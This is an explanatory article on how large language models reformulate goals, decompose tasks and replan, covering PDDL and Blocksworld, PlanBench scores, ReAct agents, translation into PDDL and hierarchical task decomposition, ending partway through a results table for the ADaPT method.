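# Goal reformulation, task decomposition and replanning by large language models in changing environments

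## Plans, goals and language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. When given a goal in ordinary words, it can write a plan, which is a sequence of steps meant to achieve that goal. Developers also connect these models to tools such as web browsers, file systems and robot arms, so that the model's output triggers real actions and the results return to it as text. A plan that reads well can then still fail, because each step has to be possible when its turn comes and the last step has to leave things as the user wanted them.

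Three abilities matter when tasks are long or circumstances change. Goal reformulation means rewording a goal, reordering its parts, spelling out more or fewer of its conditions, translating it into formal notation, or revising the goal itself. Task decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks that together achieve the goal. Replanning means making a new plan from the current state when the old one is no longer valid or suitable.

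Much of the vocabulary for testing these abilities comes from automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that goes back to the STRIPS planner of 1971. Its definitions are strict enough for a program to check each step of a plan, which makes them a good starting point, although few real tasks are so clearly defined.

### The planning problem

A planning problem consists of a domain, an initial state and a goal. The domain defines which facts can be true or false and which actions exist. The initial state is the set of facts that are true at the start, and the goal is the set of conditions that must hold in the final state. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2022) write this as P = ⟨D, I, G⟩ in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models. One of their two domains is Blocksworld, in which a single hand moves blocks one at a time to build specified stacks. Blocksworld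 has five kinds of fact: a block is on another block, a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing is on top of it and it is not in the hand), the hand is holding a block, and the hand is empty.

An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it changes. Add effects become true and delete effects become false. Everything else stays as it was. If s is the set of facts that are true now, an action a is applicable when pre(a) ⊆ s, and the next state is

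s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Planning researchers write all this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. One file describes the domain and a second describes the particular problem. This is the Blocksworld action that sets a held block on top of another:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
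  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (handempty)
               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

The question marks introduce variables, which a plan fills with actual blocks. To stack ?x on ?y, the hand must hold ?x and ?y must be clear, meaning that nothing sits on it. Afterwards ?x is clear and sits on ?y, ?y is no longer clear, and the hand is empty. The domain has three more actions. Picking up takes a clear block from the table, and unstacking lifts a clear block off the one beneath it. Both require an empty hand. Putting down returns a held block to the table.

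### A three-block example

Suppose block C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions get there:

| Step | Action | Preconditions, and where each comes from | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty (all true at the start) | The hand holds C; A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | The hand holds C (step 1) | C is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
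| 3 | Pick up B | B is on the table and clear (start); the hand is empty (step 2) | The hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | The hand holds B (step 3); C is clear (step 2) | B is on C and clear; C is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is on the table (start) and clear (step 1); the hand is empty (step 4) | The hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A (step 5); B is clear (step 4) | A is on B; the hand is empty |

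B has to go onto C before A goes onto B, because the two subgoals interfere. The plan is also as short as possible, since all three blocks have to move (C only to free A) and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to release it.

Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, distinguish executable plans from valid ones. A plan is executable if each action is applicable in the state reached when its turn comes. It is valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. The first four steps of the six-step plan are executable but not valid, since they leave A on the table. A plan that starts by picking up A is not executable, because C is in the way, however well the later steps suit the goal.

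These definitions assume that the planner knows the whole initial state, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that only the plan's own actions change the world. If somebody moves a block halfway through, the remaining steps may no longer apply.

### Classical planners and prompted models

A classical planner is a search program. A simple one works out which actions apply in the initial state, computes the states they lead to, and repeats the process from those states until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. The three-block world has only 22 states, so the search is trivial. With five blocks there are 866, and with a few dozen there are far more than any computer could list. Practical planners therefore use heuristics, rough estimates of the distance to the goal, to decide which states to explore first. A planner is sound if it returns only valid plans, and complete if it finds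 a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory.

A language model writes its plan as text, one token at a time, and nothing in that procedure ensures that each action's preconditions are met. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp note in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) that such planning guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. They address soundness by running every plan through VAL, a program that replays a plan against the PDDL model, and discarding the plans that fail. No similar check can guarantee completeness, because a valid plan may still exist when the model fails to produce one.

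The goal of stacking block A on B, B on C and C on A is impossible because the blocks would form a loop. A complete planner would run out of states to try and so discover that no plan reaches the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten unsolvable tasks, one of them a cyclic tower, in a set of fifty. The four models they tested (GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in versions from 2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite) recognised the impossibility in 32 of 360 attempts. None of the four is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work at length before answering, so the result may understate what current systems can do.

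In exchange, a language model offers breadth. It accepts a problem in plain sentences, without a PDDL file, and has general knowledge about what actions do. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, divide planning into two jobs: discovering which actions are available and what they do, and then ordering them so that they support the goal without undoing one another. A classical planner does only the second job, because somebody has already described the actions in the domain file. Language models, they argued, had an advantage at discovering actions but were very bad at ordering them. Recipes and wedding plans need little ordering or have forgiving readers, so models could look like capable planners in casual use.

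Scores at the time were consistent with that argument. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems of three to five blocks when the prompt was in English, but only 75 when it was in PDDL. Corrêa and colleagues later gave newer models the PDDL files for 360 new and much harder tasks, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, solved 245. The best of three classical planners solved 234 within its limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Even a complete planner can reach such limits before it finds a plan. So the lack of a guarantee no longer implies fewer solved problems, at least when any valid plan is acceptable. The model's plans still need to be checked, and the model needs a cluster of graphics processors for work that the planner attempts on a single core.

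### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through tools. On each turn it receives an observation, reasons about it in text and issues an action, and the outcome becomes the next observation. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, supplies the tools and memory and keeps the loop going. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's software-development agent, as a loop of this sort, in which the model receives the user's input and generates either a tool call or a reply. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so an agent's score always depends on the harness as well as the model.

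The early form of the loop is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). They enlarged the set of actions A to include L, the set of all possible text. A piece of text from L, which they call a thought, does not affect the environment or return an observation. It only joins the context from which the model produces its next output. In the three-block problem, the model might produce the thought that block C is blocking block A and must be moved first, and then unstack C from A. The model can also use thoughts to break a goal into parts, track progress, or adjust the plan when something unexpected happens.

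Yao and colleagues tested this on PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, with only one or two example runs in the prompt for the interactive tasks. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and 10 points higher in WebShop, a simulated online shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance to the close resemblance between the example problems and the test problems, not to alternating thoughts with actions. It also found that trivial changes to the examples, such as synonyms, could disrupt the performance. Codex still uses the loop, but the early scores are poor evidence that writing thoughts between actions makes a model plan better.

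An agent can settle the whole plan before it acts, or choose each action after seeing the result of the last. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent allowed enough turns can always do at least as well as a system that only plans in advance, because it can fetch the task description, work out a complete plan and then carry it out. In their tests, however, GPT-4o solved 77.5% of 40 solvable tasks when it had to hand over a full plan after step-by-step reasoning, and only 40.0% as a ReAct agent. An inapplicable action ended the run, and about two thirds of the agents' runs on solvable tasks ended that way. The agents could inspect the current state at any time, but only 7.3% of their actions followed such a check. Ending the run after one inapplicable action is harsh, and the researchers acknowledge that an environment that only reported the error would be easier for agents.

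Full plans also work well when tools behave predictably. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), Chen and colleagues tested agents on questions whose answers require several look-ups in databases or documents. They found that agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it only when necessary were about as accurate as agents that planned one step at a time, and used two to three times fewer tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. This result may not carry over to less predictable settings. Chen and colleagues think the right amount of advance planning depends on how uncertain the environment is, which seems right, but they say this has not yet been cleanly tested.

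### Scoring a plan

Where a formal model of the domain exists, the basic measure of a plan is whether it is valid. VAL or a similar program replays the plan and reports the first action that fails, if any. Coverage, reported in figures such as 245 out of 360, is the number of problems for which a system finds a valid plan.

A plan's cost is separate from its validity. If all actions cost the same, the cost is the plan's length. One PlanBench problem starts with a yellow block on an orange one and a red block on a blue one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block out of the way, then unnecessarily took the red block off the blue one. Its plan was valid but took six actions when four would have been enough. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues score a successful plan by dividing the shortest possible length by the actual length, which would give this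 plan 4/6, or about 0.67.

Web and software tasks rarely come with a formal model, so their benchmarks usually measure task success with a script that checks the end state. This doesn't show whether a successful agent broke a rule along the way, or how close a failed one came. Even on formal tasks, the success rate leaves out a lot. When Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues simply asked Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for a plan, 45% of its plans for solvable tasks were executable but only 25% reached the goal.

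The quality of a plan also depends on chance, because the same prompt can yield a good plan on one attempt and a bad one on the next. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved in one attempt, and pass@k is the share solved in at least one of k attempts. If every attempt at every task succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with a pass@1 of 50% has a pass@4 of about 94%. A model that always solves half the tasks and never the rest also has a pass@1 of 50%, but more attempts don't improve its score. Pass@k is useful when someone can check each attempt and discard the failures, as with drafts of a program, but it is misleading for an agent whose first attempt takes effect immediately, such as by sending a payment or deleting a file.

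## Recognising and restating a goal

All these scores require a goal to check the plan against, and a language model can receive a goal in many forms. The term "goal reformulation" covers three abilities. A model may have to recognise that two descriptions state the same goal. It may have to turn a loose request, such as "put these blocks in order", into conditions that a program can check. Or it may have to replace the old goal because the user now wants something else. Only the third involves a change in the user's intention, which often makes the old plan useless and requires the model to replan.

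### One goal, several descriptions

If g is the set of conditions in a goal, a state s satisfies the goal when g ⊆ s. Sets have no order, so reordering the conditions does not change the goal. If g′ contains only some of the conditions in g, then g ⊆ s implies g′ ⊆ s, so any plan that achieves g also achieves g′. The reverse does not hold, because a plan for g′ may not achieve the remaining conditions in g.

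The six-action plan for the three-block problem ends with A on B and B on C, so it also achieves the shorter goal of having A on B. That shorter goal can be achieved in only four actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, and stack A on B. The four-action plan fails the two-condition goal because it leaves B on the table. To repair it, the agent has to take A off B, move B onto C and put A back, which brings the total to ten actions. A plan can always be reused when the goal is reduced to some of its original conditions, though it may take more actions than the shorter goal requires, in this case two more.

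A longer list of conditions isn't always a stricter goal, however. If there are only three blocks, and A is on B and B is on C, then C must be on the table, A must be clear and the hand must be empty, so adding those three conditions to the goal makes no difference. If there were a fourth block, D, they would matter, since D could be on top of A, underneath C or in the hand. Whether two lists describe the same goal therefore depends on which states are possible, so comparing their wording is not enough.

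### How PlanBench tests recognition

PlanBench began as seven tests that Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) published in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*. The final version, from 2023, added plan verification:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Plan generation | Write a valid plan for a new problem |
| Cost-optimal planning | Write a valid plan with the lowest possible cost |
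| Plan verification | Decide whether a given plan is valid and, if not, identify what goes wrong |
| Reasoning about plan execution | List the facts that are true after a given sequence of actions |
| Goal reformulation | Solve the example problem again with its goal in a different form |
| Plan reuse | Solve a problem for which the first part of the example plan is enough |
| Replanning | Write a new plan after an unexpected change |
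| Plan generalisation | Extend the pattern behind an example plan to a new problem |

The whole process is automatic. A program generates problems in PDDL, and a classical planner called Fast Downward supplies reference plans. A second program translates the PDDL into English, using a fixed sentence template for each fact and action. The model must write one action per line so that the same templates can turn its answer back into PDDL for VAL to check. Any valid plan counts as correct, even if it differs from the reference, and an answer counts as wrong if the program cannot extract a plan from it. Valmeekam and colleagues produced about 26,250 prompts this way for Blocksworld, a delivery domain called Logistics, and obfuscated versions of both. They published baseline scores mainly for Blocksworld.

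A goal-reformulation prompt contains the rules of the domain, one solved example and a new problem with the same starting state and the same goal, worded differently. The goal can be reworded in three ways. The first changes the order of its conditions. The second replaces the example's full goal, which lists every fact of the final state, including that the hand is empty, with a partial goal that names only a few of those facts. The third does the reverse, replacing a partial goal with a full one.

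The table shows the share of 600 Blocksworld problems that each of three OpenAI models solved. The GPT-3 column comes from a 2023 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, which used an earlier version of the tests. The table includes plan reuse for comparison.

| Test | GPT-3 (original 2020 model) | InstructGPT-3 (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conditions shuffled | 76.6% | 77.8% | 76.8% |
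| Full goal to partial goal | 67.8% | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| Partial goal to full goal | 20.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Plan reuse | 0% | 17.0% | 65.3% |

### What the scores measure

InstructGPT-3 found valid plans for only 6.8% of new problems, so most of its 77.8% score must have come from the example plan rather than its own planning. Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out that in all three goal tests the model only had to repeat the example plan.

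That is surprising for the partial-to-full test, because a plan for a partial goal need not achieve the full one. The prompts in the PlanBench appendix show why it happens. The Blocksworld prompt uses the same problem as the plan-generation example, in which the orange block starts under the yellow one. The partial goal is to have the orange block on the red one, and the example plan moves the yellow block to the table and then stacks the orange block on the red one. The full goal lists exactly the facts that are true at that point, including that the yellow block is on the table and the red block is still on the blue one, so copying the plan works. A copied plan would have been two actions short if the full goal had put the yellow block on the orange one. The printed prompts for Logistics and obfuscated Blocksworld follow the same pattern.

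A program that ignored the goal and copied the example would score 100% on all three goal tests. It would fail on plan reuse, because the new goal describes a state partway through the example plan, and the full plan continues past that state. GPT-3 and InstructGPT-3 did far worse on plan reuse than on shuffled goals, as you would expect from models that copy with little regard for the goal. GPT-4 did much better, so copying explains less of its performance.

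Another weakness of the shuffling test is that a goal with only one condition cannot be shuffled. The printed Blocksworld example has such a goal, so its prompt contains the same problem twice. GPT-4 solved it with a six-action plan, although the four-action answer was already in the prompt. It is unclear how many of the 600 problems have one-condition goals, but for those problems the test measures whether a model can repeat an answer.

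Even copying went wrong when the goal became longer. In an example from the 2022 version, GPT-3 reproduced the four correct actions and then added four more. The first of these was to lift the red block off the orange one, but the red block was on the table. The longer list of conditions may have prompted the extra actions, although all the conditions were already true.

GPT-4's printed answer to the partial-to-full problem has a different fault. It needlessly moves the red block to the table, as GPT-4's plan-generation answer also does. This move is harmless when the goal is only to have the orange block on the red one, but the full goal also requires the red block to be on the blue one. Unnecessary moves like this could explain much of GPT-4's drop from 87% to 58%. Yet Valmeekam and colleagues list this answer as a success, along with a plan-reuse answer that contains the same mistake.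 Either the printed labels are wrong or the checker failed to test some conditions of full goals, in which case GPT-4's 58% and 65.3% are both too high.

Goal-reformulation scores for models newer than GPT-4 are hard to find. The public leaderboard for PlanBench uses zero-shot prompts, which contain no solved example, so it cannot cover goal-reformulation tests, which depend on one. Running the old tests on current models would also be less informative than it was for earlier models. Gemini 3.1 Pro can solve many planning problems far larger than these, so it could probably pass by working out each plan afresh, without recognising that the goal was the same. A better test of recognition would mix equivalent goals with goals that differ in one condition, so that copying the plan fails.

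*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of rewording on 350 families of logically equivalent questions. One kind of variant replaces "if P then Q" with its contrapositive, "if not Q then not P". With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4-mini had a base accuracy of 98.9% but a consistency of only 60.3% across whole families. It had the most trouble with contrapositives and very little with changes from active to passive voice. With reasoning set to high, its family consistency rose to 85.4%, while its base accuracy fell to 96.0%. The larger GPT-5.4 reached 86.6% consistency with or without reasoning, and o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, reached 96.9%.

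A model can answer one wording of a question almost perfectly and another much less reliably. It is uncertain how far this applies to planning. Planning goals are usually plain lists of facts, which are easier to compare than a pair of conditional sentences, but recognising a goal may also require knowing which states are possible.

### From a request to a formal goal

Users rarely supply a list of goal conditions, so someone or something else has to write it. In 2023, Liu and colleagues (in a system called LLM+P) and Xie and colleagues treated this as machine translation. A language model translated the task description into PDDL, and a classical planner then solved it. This combines the model's ability to interpret ordinary language with the planner's soundness. Early results from LLM+P suggested that this worked better than having the model write the plan itself.

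Suppose a user with the same three blocks asks for "one tower, in alphabetical order from the top". The model receives this request with the domain file and a description of the current state. It has to work out which objects the user means, here all three blocks. It then has to express the request in the vocabulary of the domain, which has no term for a tower or for alphabetical order. Both ideas have to become facts about which block is on which. The result goes into a problem file:

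```
(define (problem tower)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects a b c)
  (:init (on c a) (ontable a) (ontable b)
         (clear c) (clear b) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on a b) (on b c))))
```

The planner reads this file with the domain file and searches for a plan. VAL can check the plan by replaying it, and a template or another model call can turn the actions back into English.

Some requests also concern what happens along the way, such as washing a cup before putting it on a shelf. Conditions on the final state cannot capture that order. The Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark for language models that plan for agents in simulated surroundings, expresses it in a simple form of linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions on a sequence of states. According to Embodied Agent Eval's *Goal Interpretation*, part of the benchmark's documentation, the model receives the initial state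 and an instruction, then returns an ordered sequence of actions and the facts that must hold at the end. The grading program parses the answer and handles formatting errors and invented objects or states. Because the benchmark grades the goal separately, a misunderstood instruction can be distinguished from a later planning error.

### Valid PDDL, wrong goal

A planner has no access to what the user meant. If the model writes down the wrong goal, the planner will solve the wrong problem, and VAL will confirm that the plan is valid. The alphabetical tower can go wrong in several ways:

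| Goal in the problem file | What happens |
|---|---|
| `(and (on a b) (on b c))` | The planner builds the right tower |
| `(and (on a b) (on b c) (ontable c))` | The same, since C has to be on the table anyway |
| `(and (on c b) (on b a))` | The planner finds a valid six-action plan for an upside-down tower |
| `(on a b)` | The planner finds a valid four-action plan that leaves C out of the tower |
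| `(and (on a b) (on b c) (on c a))` | The file is valid PDDL, but no plan exists |
| `(and (on a b) (on b c)` | A bracket is missing, so the planner cannot read the file |

Only the last two mistakes can be detected without checking the user's request. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) built *Planetarium*, a benchmark for translation into PDDL, because earlier evaluations often accepted any file that a planner could solve. A model could therefore pass by writing a solvable problem unrelated to its instructions.

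*Planetarium* compares the model's problem file with a correct one, and the comparison has to accept every correct way of writing the goal. The program first turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every fact and lines connecting each fact to its objects. The lines record the order of the objects, so "A on B" and "B on A" have different graphs. The program then adds to each goal whatever must be true in every reachable state that satisfies it, such as C being on the table in the three-block tower. Finally, it looks for a one-to-one matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

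For a request such as "make a tower of height 3", any three blocks will do, so a second mode treats the blocks in the goal as interchangeable. Zuo and colleagues prove that the method accepts a file exactly when it represents an equivalent problem. But filling in the implied facts efficiently requires separate code for each domain, and they wrote it for only three: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot that carries balls between rooms) and Floor Tile (robots that paint a grid).

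The parser could read 96.1% of the problem files written by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% were correct. Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model, did best after further training on examples of the task, with 34.2% correct.

The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% overstates how often GPT-4o misunderstood the goal. Many models declared types for their objects, as other published versions of these domains do, although the domain files in the prompt had none. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored these declarations. The test also covers the objects and the initial state, so some failures are unrelated to the goal. Even so, the fact that a file was solvable was very weak evidence that it was correct.

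Some task descriptions in *Planetarium* list each fact explicitly. Others are abstract, such as an instruction to turn each stack upside down, and the model has to infer the facts. Zuo and colleagues found that models had particular difficulty with abstract descriptions and with problems that involve many facts.

### Translation with current models

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having the language model write the domain file as well as the problem file. A model acting as orchestrator first turns the request into a structured list of the environment, the agents, their goals and their constraints. It then writes both PDDL files from the list, and a classical planner looks for a plan. The orchestrator reads the logs from the planner and a validator and chooses a specialised prompt for the next repair. Some of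 these prompts have fixed jobs, such as correcting syntax or checking the order of events, and the orchestrator can also have a new one written for the current problem. After at most four rounds, another call to the model puts the final plan into English.

Given one of the fixed prompts, a language model compares the constraints in the user's text with those in the PDDL. This check can catch a wrong goal, which the validator cannot do because it receives only the PDDL. The orchestrator's instructions also warn it to look out for "lax goal conditions". However, the comparison is not guaranteed to be correct, because a language model makes it.

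The 2026 revision of the paper includes GPT-5.4. The table gives success rates with and without the PDDL system, averaged over three runs of 50 problems. The first four tasks are planning problems from PlanBench, and the last three are everyday scheduling questions from Natural Plan, a Google benchmark.

| Task | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with PDDL | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with PDDL |
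|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Obfuscated Logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9% | 85.3% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Meeting planning | 85.3% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| Trip planning | 5.3% | 3.3% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

On the PlanBench problems, GPT-5.4 did far better when a planner handled the search, while Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve. Without the planner, GPT-5.4 did much worse than Gemini, which is odd and may be partly due to differences in settings, so GPT-5.4's improvement may not be typical.

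La Malfa and colleagues scored the final plans, not the formal goals, but a system that solves every problem must nearly always have the goal right. GPT-4o's 24.8% on *Planetarium* is far lower, though the two results aren't directly comparable. PlanBench's templates state one fact at a time and can be translated into PDDL almost word for word, whereas *Planetarium*'s abstract descriptions are harder to translate. La Malfa and colleagues' scoring was also noisy. GPT-5-mini judged whether each plan agreed with the reference answer, and when it judged the same GPT-5.4 results three times, the success rate on one task varied by 12 percentage points.

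Translation can also lower success rates. On hard cases of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes along corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 78% of the time on its own and 20% with the PDDL system. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68%, whereas GPT-5-mini improved from about 13% to 34%. On a different set of tasks, *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) reports a lower best success rate for translating a request into a structured form than for writing a valid plan directly, which suggests that an unnecessary intermediate step gives the model another chance to make a mistake. Whether translation helps seems to depend on how well the model already plans and how easily the task fits into PDDL.

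The trip-planning scores come from a disagreement about what the request means. Each problem asks for an itinerary with a set number of days in each of several cities. The reference answers count a travel day as a day in both the departure and arrival cities. La Malfa and colleagues checked the answers by hand and found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the departure city. GPT-5.4 probably did the same, which would explain why it scored about 5% on its own and no better with a planner. Both readings are reasonable, and La Malfa and colleagues consider the benchmark's convention unrealistic for long journeys. A planner will produce a correct itinerary for whichever reading the model writes into the PDDL, so the user has to state the convention or the model has to ask.

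## Splitting a task into subtasks

Even when a model understands a goal correctly, the task can be too long to complete in one attempt. Developers then split the task into subtasks or have the model do it. Small subtasks are easier to carry out and check, but their results have to fit together, and a bad split can make a simple task hard.

### Hierarchical task networks

Automated planning formalizes decomposition as the hierarchical task network (HTN), which contains primitive and compound tasks. *HDDL* (2019), which introduces a notation for HTN problems, equates primitive tasks with the actions of classical planning. A compound task, such as "build a tower", is only a name until the planner replaces it with subtasks, using rules called methods. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines a method as a pair m = (c, tn), where c is a compound task and tn is a task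 network, which is a set of tasks with constraints on, for example, their order.

These four compound tasks, with their methods, are enough to build any tower of three blocks:

| Compound task | Method |
|---|---|
| Build a tower of x on y on z | Put z on the table, move y onto z, then move x onto y |
| Put z on the table | If z is already there, do nothing; otherwise clear z, lift it and put it down |
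| Move x onto y | Clear x, clear y, lift x, then stack x on y |
| Clear x | If nothing is on x, do nothing; otherwise clear the block on top of x, lift it and put it down |

The planner keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain. In the three-block problem from earlier, C starts on A, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. "Put C on the table" becomes unstacking C from A and putting it down. "Move B onto C" and "move A onto B" then take two actions each, because every block involved is clear by then. This produces the same six-action plan as before, and the planner finds it without search because the first method already puts the tasks in the right order.

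A drawback is that the plan can only be as good as the methods. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) explains that an HTN planner looks for actions that accomplish the initial task network, rather than actions that lead to a goal state. If the first method left out "put z on the table", the planner could follow the methods correctly and still build the wrong thing. People usually write the methods by hand, which *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes takes a lot of time. A language model can propose subtasks for almost any request without hand-written methods, but nothing guarantees that its proposals are sound.

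A good decomposition has to cover the whole goal, so that completing every part completes the task. The executor, the model or program that carries out the steps, must also be able to do each part. A robot with one hand, for example, can't carry out "Lift A and B together." Finally, each part has to come after the parts it depends on, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

### When subgoals interfere

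The obvious way to split the tower goal is into its two conditions, A on B and B on C. They cover the goal, and each is easy to achieve separately, but the agent has to undo whichever one it completes first to achieve the other.

If the agent starts by putting A on B, it follows the four-action plan described earlier, then has to take A off again so that B can go onto C. If it starts by putting B on C, that subgoal takes only two actions, because both blocks are clear. But C is still on A, so the agent then has to take B off C and C off A to free A. Either way, the shortest complete plan takes ten actions instead of six.

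Gerald Sussman identified this problem during his doctoral research in the early 1970s, and it became known as the Sussman anomaly. Many planners of the time completed one subgoal before starting the next, so they could not find the six-action plan. That plan interleaves the two subgoals by clearing A so that it can be moved, then putting B on C, and then putting A on B. Another remedy is to add a subgoal of getting C onto the table first, after which the agent can complete the other two in order without undoing anything.

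Modern planners solve the anomaly easily, and so should a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, given its results on the much harder problems that Corrêa and colleagues set. Subgoal interference still matters when an agent can't see the whole problem. If one agent plans for A on B and another plans for B on C, both starting from the same initial state, each can return a valid plan, but neither plan will work after the other. The first plan leaves A on B, so B can't be picked up, and the second leaves B on C, so C can't be unstacked from A.

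### Splitting in advance

The early prompting methods split the whole problem before solving any of it. In least-to-most prompting, which Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduced, the model works in two stages:

1. The prompt shows a few examples of problems split into easier ones, followed by the new problem. The model returns a list of subproblems.
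2. The model solves the subproblems one at a time. Each prompt includes the earlier subproblems and their answers, and the original problem comes last.

One test of least-to-most prompting was to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke", and then adds the "g" of "learning" to get "keg". With lists of 12 words, code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022, was right 74.0% of the time. It was right 31.8% of the time with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples show the reasoning but don't reuse the answer for a shorter list. Another test, SCAN, was to translate commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On commands that required longer sequences than the training examples, least-to-most prompting reached 99.7% and chain-of-thought prompting 16.2%.

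These tasks are unusually easy to split, and people had written examples showing the model how. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.4%. Most of the gain came from problems with at least five steps, where accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2%. On two-step problems, splitting made the model slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all the remaining GSM8K problems when a person supplied the right subproblems, so finding the split was often the hard part for that model. They also found that examples of splitting maths problems did not help with common-sense questions, so each domain needed its own prompt.

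Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, used a prompt with no examples. They first examined 100 answers to GSM8K problems that GPT-3 wrote after the instruction "Let's think step by step". Twelve were wrong because of a missing step, seven because of a miscalculation and 27 because the model misunderstood the problem. To prevent missing steps, they told the model to devise a plan and then carry it out, all in a single response. A second call extracted the final number from that response.

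Telling GPT-3 to make a plan raised its average accuracy across six sets of arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer prompt, which also told the model to list the relevant variables and calculate intermediate results, reached 76.7%. The extra instructions contributed more than the plan did, although listing the variables without making a plan was worse than the original prompt. Plans of this kind could do little about misunderstandings, the largest group of errors.

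Plan-and-solve's advantage has not lasted on easy maths. A model that already writes out every step gains little from an instruction to plan them. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, which scored 93.5% on GSM8K with a simple chain-of-thought prompt and 92.1% with plan-and-solve.

### Splitting only after a failure

It is difficult to know in advance which parts of a task need splitting. An agent looking for a mug may see one at once or have to search every cupboard. Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *ADAPT*, therefore let the agent try each task whole and split it only if the attempt failed. Their system, ADaPT, is a short recursive program that calls a language model in two roles, as executor and as planner:

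```
adapt(task, depth):
    if depth > max_depth: return failure
    if executor(task) succeeds: return success
    subtasks, operator = planner(task)
    if operator is AND:
        run adapt(subtask, depth + 1) on each in order
        succeed only if all of them succeed
    if operator is OR:
        run adapt(subtask, depth + 1) on each in order
        stop and succeed as soon as one succeeds
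```

The executor is a ReAct agent that is given examples of basic skills, such as cleaning an object it is holding. It reports either "task completed" or "task failed", and the program relies on that report. The planner usually writes three to five subtasks.

One of the tasks is to put a clean mug on a desk in an unfamiliar house. It unfolds like this:

1. At depth 1, the executor tries the whole task and fails.
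2. The planner splits it into finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on the desk, joined by AND.
3. At depth 2, the executor tries to find a mug and fails.
4. The planner splits that subtask into looking on the countertop and looking in the cabinet, joined by OR.
5. At depth 3, the executor looks on the countertop. It looks in the cabinet only if there is no mug on the countertop.
6. Once it has a mug, the program goes back to depth 2, where the executor cleans the mug and puts it on the desk without further splitting.

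A system that planned only once would have failed at step 3. Prasad and colleagues compared ADaPT with several other methods, using GPT-3.5 for all of them. These included "Try again", which repeats the whole task, and Reflexion, which does the same after writing notes on what went wrong. The tests were 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, 100 purchases in WebShop and 200 tasks in TextCraft, a new text game about crafting Minecraft items.

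| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3% | 32% | 19% |
| Plan once, then execute | 43.3% | 17% | 27% |
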